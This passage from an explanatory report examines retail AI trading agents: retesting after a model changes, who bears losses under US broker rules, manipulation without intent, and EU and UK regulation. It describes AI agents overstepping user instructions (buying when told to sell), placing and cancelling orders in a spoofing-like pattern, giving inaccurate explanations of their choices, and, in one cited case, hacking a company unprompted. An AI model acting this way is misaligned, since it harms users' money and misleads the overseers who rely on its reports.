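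The comparison measured only the quality of the trades, so it does not show that developers can swap models freely. In LiveMACE, two models earned almost the same return even though one broke the rules much more often. A prompt that took 24 revisions to work with one model may also fail with another, which might interpret "up to 33%" differently or give more weight to the first paragraph.

After changing the model, the developer should replay the saved situations and compare how often each model breaks instructions, how large its orders are and how often it trades. The developer should then test the new model in paper trading. Limits enforced in code need less retesting, but a model that trades faster or formats its orders differently can expose a fault that the old one never triggered.

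The model can also change without the developer choosing a new one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* warns that companies update hosted models without notice. STEWARD switches automatically between models from two companies if one becomes unavailable, so both need testing. Every trace should record which model was used, and running a small set of replays each day could catch an unannounced update.

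Models released since the June comparison, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, may follow instructions better. But a developer who switches to one can't confirm this from the old model's test results.

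## Who must answer for the agent's trades

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes make a trade that its user didn't want. Suppose a user tells an agent to sell a chip stock if it falls 15% below the purchase price. The stock falls that far, but the agent treats the fall as temporary and buys another $300 of it. If the price then halves, the user loses $150 on the extra purchase, on top of the losses on the shares the agent should have sold.

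The customer will probably bear that loss. US brokers have legal duties that no contract can remove, but these mostly concern whether an order is affordable, free of obvious errors and honest, and this order was all three. The law is largely unsettled on whether anyone must also make sure that the order matched the customer's instructions.

### What each party accepts

Five parties had a part in the trade.

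| Party | Part in the trade | Usual position on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Wrote the instruction and funded the account | Accepts it |
| Broker | Took the order and holds the shares | Answers for handling the order, not for the agent's decision |
| Agent provider | Built the prompt, memory and tools | Often supplies the software "as is," with no warranty |
| Model developer | Trained the model that misread the instruction | Doesn't guarantee that the output is accurate |
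| Exchange | Matched the order with a seller | Can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, but this one was at the market price |

Robinhood holds customers who connect their own agents "ultimately responsible for the trades your AI agent places." It warns that agents can "misinterpret instructions" and accepts no responsibility for the resulting losses. Customers must also monitor their positions and make sure the agent is working as intended, although Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the company classifies connected agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit.

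Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 barred users from relying on its service to buy or sell securities, because the company wasn't a registered broker or adviser. Anthropic's models now power some of Robinhood's hosted agents, so customers should check which terms apply to them.

The term "third-party tool" fairly describes an agent that the customer chose and connected, but it fits a hosted agent much less well, because the broker also provides that agent and decides which models to offer.

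A disclaimer can't excuse a broker from the Securities Exchange Act, the main US law on brokers and exchanges, because Section 29(a) voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or its rules. Robinhood's terms might defeat a claim for the $150, but they wouldn't protect the company from regulators if it had skipped a check that the law requires. The customer can't recover the money from SIPC either, because it protects customers when a broker fails and doesn't cover investments that lose value.

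### Checks that protect the broker and the market

The US rule most like an agent's pre-trade checks is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, or give customers access through their own. Their controls must reject an order that would:

- take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold
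- exceed set limits on price or size, or appear to duplicate another order
- break a rule that applies before an order is entered, or involve a security that the customer may not trade

The broker generally has to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely on limits in the customer's agent. Its chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

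The $300 purchase would pass all of these checks because the customer had the cash, the price was normal, and the order was small and not a duplicate. The financial checks exist to limit the broker's exposure, and a customer who loses $150 of their own cash owes the broker nothing.

A broker can't compare an outside agent's order with the customer's instruction, because the instruction is in the customer's conversation with an AI company and the broker receives only the order. A broker that hosts the agent has both, but the rule doesn't require it to compare them. Many retail brokers also send orders to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills them itself or passes them to an exchange, so the firm with direct access to the exchange may know even less about what the customer wanted.

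The rule is much better suited to runaway software. By 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had installed new code on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. That morning, a signal meant for the new code activated old code on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but no software enforced it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. An automatic block at $2 million could have prevented most of the loss, but such a block would not stop a $300 order for the wrong trade.

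### Supervision by the broker

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business (Rule 3110). The rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology, according to FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

One risk in that report is that an agent may act beyond what its user intended or authorised, as happened with the $300 purchase. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions, when to involve a person and how to restrict what the agent can do. It also suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version used. But this guidance is for firms that use AI themselves, and it doesn't require a broker to supervise an agent that a customer has connected.

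FINRA returned to the subject on 27 January 2026 with *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, in which Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, described six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. One type analyses market conditions, generates trading strategies and executes the trades. Ruppert said these observations created no new requirements. *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that FINRA invited firms to share their experience.

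By December, FINRA was more cautious. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms had told the regulator they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggestions for 2027 include giving agents narrow access, keeping detailed logs, deciding who can shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems.

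A broker that followed this last suggestion wouldn't let its own agent place an order but could let a customer's agent trade overnight. One reasonable argument for the difference is that a firm's agent might reach thousands of accounts, while a customer's agent risks only money that the customer has chosen to give it. The argument is much weaker for hosted agents, because one faulty prompt from the broker can affect every customer who uses them.

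### What counts as a recommendation

Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, could give our customer more protection. It requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account. The duty doesn't apply if the broker makes no recommendation, as in an ordinary self-directed trade.

Whether something is a recommendation depends on the circumstances, including whether it could reasonably be seen as a call to action and how closely it is tailored to the customer. Regulators don't appear to have publicly applied this test to retail trading agents.

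| Situation | Is the broker making a recommendation? |
|---|---|
| The customer's own agent picks a stock and the broker only executes the order | Probably not |
| The broker's hosted agent carries out "Buy $200 of Ford stock" | Probably not, because the customer chose the stock |
| The broker's hosted agent looks for opportunities and suggests a particular stock | Probably |
| The broker advertises agentic accounts to everyone | Probably not |
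| The broker advises a particular customer to open one | Probably, because the rule covers account types |

A hosted agent that buys without asking is harder to classify, because the customer never receives a suggestion to accept or reject. The broker could argue that the agent is only carrying out the customer's strategy. The argument is convincing for "sell after a 15% fall," but not for "outperform," which leaves almost every choice to the software.

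An agent with broad discretion over a customer's account could make the broker an investment adviser under US law. Brokers can give advice without registering as advisers only if the advice is solely incidental to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. In 2019 the SEC concluded that unlimited discretion over a customer's account doesn't meet this test. Registered advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, which continue after any single recommendation.

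The companies that build outside agents may have to register too. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the US law firm Debevoise, explains that an adviser is broadly anyone in the business of giving advice on securities for compensation. A developer whose tool places trades for others could also count as a broker, depending on what the tool does. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, adds that it is unclear whether the adviser would be the agent's developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. The lawyers expect the SEC may decide this case by case, with years of litigation.

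If Regulation Best Interest does apply, a broker may find it hard to show that an agent complied. Debevoise notes that the firm must be able to show that it considered the customer's circumstances, the costs and the reasonable alternatives. An agent's own explanation would be poor evidence of this. DX's models picked tokens partly by name while citing market data, so a broker that saved their explanations would have had an inaccurate record of why they chose those tokens.

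Disclosure may matter as much as the quality of the advice. Debevoise describes how the SEC charged the investment firm BlueCrest with failing to disclose that an algorithm managed much of its clients' money and performed worse than its human traders. BlueCrest's generic references to "quantitative strategies" weren't enough. The firm was an adviser, so the case doesn't settle what a broker must disclose. Still, a company that knows its hosted agents do worse than its other customers would be unwise to rely on a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

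### Manipulation without intent

Most US rules against market manipulation depend on what a person intended. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it before it fills, usually to create a false impression of demand. Securities fraud generally requires an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness.

Suppose a user tells an agent to sell 100 shares at the best price. The agent places several buy orders just below the market price, sells the shares as the price rises slightly, and then cancels the buy orders. A person who planned this would be spoofing. But the agent may have placed the buy orders because one run rated the stock as underpriced, and cancelled them because the next run rated it differently. This is quite plausible, since some of the models DX tested usually chose a different trade when given the same situation again.

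The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, has held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, according to LexBlog. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules apply to AI, but didn't explain how to establish intent when the software makes its own decisions. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything could replace intent if no person is behind a financial crime.

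The user's own words would settle some cases. An instruction such as "Make it look as if there are lots of buyers" is strong evidence of intent, even if the agent worked out the details. A user who left the agent running after the broker warned them about suspicious orders might be reckless. Without either kind of evidence, a regulator might find it easier to show that the broker failed to supervise the trading than that the user manipulated the market.

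Brokers have to look for these patterns whatever the customer intended. FINRA criticises firms that don't monitor customers' trading for spoofing, compare activity across customers, or update their alerts when their business changes. Thousands of customers switching to AI agents is surely such a change. If hundreds of agents bought the same small stock within an hour, as DX's agents did with FEET, it could look like a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters push up a price and then sell. FINRA has seen these schemes use both deceived investors and hijacked accounts. To distinguish such a scheme from agents trading alike because they share a model, the broker would need to know which orders came from agents and which models those agents used.

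An agent can also create suspicious trades between one customer's own accounts. A Robinhood customer can have up to ten individual investing accounts, including the agentic one. If the customer sells a thinly traded stock by hand from another account while the agent buys it, the two orders could match. This would resemble a wash trade, which creates the appearance of trading without a real change of ownership, even if the customer didn't know the agent was buying.

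### The lawmakers' questions and the SEC's position

On 23 June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC Chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about these products, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026). The main ones were:

- Did the SEC approve agentic trading, or give brokers guidance, before they launched it?
- Has it required safeguards such as limits on funding, positions and order size?
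- When is an AI developer liable for an agent's trades, and when must it register as a broker or adviser?
- Does a customer's choice of a third-party agent change or remove any of the broker's duties?
- Has the SEC studied herding, prompt injection and trading on false information?
- Does it have enough legal authority, or does Congress need to act?

The lawmakers' letter asked the SEC for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response by 13 August, and there appears to have been none since, though the SEC may have replied privately. The lawmakers were members of the minority party and could not compel an answer.

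The SEC has continued to work on AI more generally, now under the name "super intelligence." *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) reports that the agency scheduled a roundtable for 9 November on the technology's uses, risks and costs. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will keep checking brokers' recommendations, including those about account types. In October, the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). None of this appears to settle who is responsible for a retail customer's own agent.

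New rules on the subject don't seem close. Sidley Austin lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), describe most of the rules on the SEC's spring agenda as strongly deregulatory. elmerdata.ai found no agentic trading rule in Atkins's July statement on that agenda. The lawmakers also want the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which it withdrew in June 2025.

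In a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins argued for flexibility and placed AI in a long line of tools that includes the telegraph and the electronic order book. In the 1990s, the SEC let electronic trading systems develop under case-by-case guidance before writing rules for them. Atkins warned that choosing models for firms, or making today's technology the standard, would become outdated. Atkins also acknowledged that opaque models make decisions hard to understand and that widely used tools can spread errors quickly. Atkins's answer was that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them.

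Interactive Brokers moved to autonomous trading so quickly that a detailed rule written in June could have been out of date by October, which supports part of this argument. But that speed also supports the lawmakers' concern, because customers are already trading under terms that the brokers wrote.

elmerdata.ai identifies the main gap in Atkins's principle. If the broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects them, it's unclear which of them "deployed" the tool. The SEC could answer this without choosing a model or setting a technical standard. It could, for example, explain which of a broker's duties still apply when a customer brings an outside agent, and when a hosted agent's choice counts as a recommendation. That would leave companies free to change the technology and give customers a much clearer idea of what protection they have.

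### Rules in the EU and UK

The EU has more detailed rules for trading software. MiFID II, its main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically decides such things as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. An unsupervised trading agent fits this definition well. Article 17 requires investment firms that trade this way to test their systems and have effective risk controls, and a technical standard, RTS 6, adds the details.

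| Subject | What RTS 6 requires of the firm |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the algorithm separately from live trading |
| Launch | Set limits in advance on such things as the number of instruments, order sizes and venues |
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders with unusual prices or excessive values or volumes, and cap the number of messages |
| Monitoring | Watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
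| Kill function | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
| Review | Assess and validate its systems every year |

These requirements would catch many of the faults described in earlier sections, although a kill function that cancels orders still leaves positions open. But they apply to investment firms, and our customer isn't one. MiFID II generally exempts people who trade only their own money, unless they are members of a trading venue, have direct electronic access to one or meet certain other conditions. Someone using an ordinary retail app doesn't have direct access, because they can't control the exact fraction of a second when an order enters the market. The rules therefore probably don't require a retail customer to test an agent before connecting it to a broker such as Scalable Capital.

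The rules are different if the firm provides the agent. Since 2012, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has treated the automatic execution of trading signals as portfolio management when the client doesn't have to act on each trade. A firm needs authorisation for this service and must check that it suits the client. The same reasoning would probably cover a hosted agent that chooses trades overnight. In 2024, ESMA also reminded firms that their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI.

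The UK kept similar rules on algorithmic trading after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), takes a similar view of automatically copied trades. The FCA's broader Consumer Duty has required firms since 2023 to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Unlike Regulation Best Interest, it applies even if the firm hasn't made a recommendation. A broker that knew connected agents often treated "up to 33%" as a target might therefore have to warn customers or change its service, even if another company had built the agents. The duty doesn't make the broker responsible for every bad trade. The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan to introduce new rules specifically for AI.

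In 2021, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, issued guidance recommending that regulators require firms to make senior managers responsible for their AI, to test it before use and to monitor it continuously. Its 2025 report on AI in capital markets describes newer uses and risks. Neither document is binding, and the 2021 guidance covers brokers and asset managers, not customers who bring their own agents.

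### Trading without a broker

Most of these duties apply only when there is a regulated firm between the customer and the market. Terminal Pro's agents traded memecoins on a blockchain, with no broker involved. The market access rule and Regulation Best Interest apply to securities, and SEC staff took the view in February 2025 that typical memecoins aren't securities. Laws against fraud still apply, and the CFTC can pursue manipulation in some crypto markets. But if an agent misread a user's strategy, the user probably couldn't claim that anyone had breached a broker's duties.

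Providers of certain crypto trading interfaces may also avoid registering as brokers if they meet conditions that SEC staff described in a statement on 13 April 2026, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *SEC Staff Issues Statement On Broker-dealer Registration For Crypto User Interfaces* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the statement is interim, expires after five years and can be withdrawn sooner. An agent that chooses trades does far more than an interface that helps a user prepare a trade, so the statement may not cover its developer.

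Atkins wants the SEC to consider how the definitions of exchange, broker and clearing agency apply to onchain trading, and to clarify when vaults fall under securities and adviser law. Those changes could eventually cover some agents like DX's. The EU already licenses many crypto firms under a separate law, MiCA, but MiCA excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. DX's vaults might not qualify for that exclusion, because the laboratory ran the agents and held the key that let them trade.
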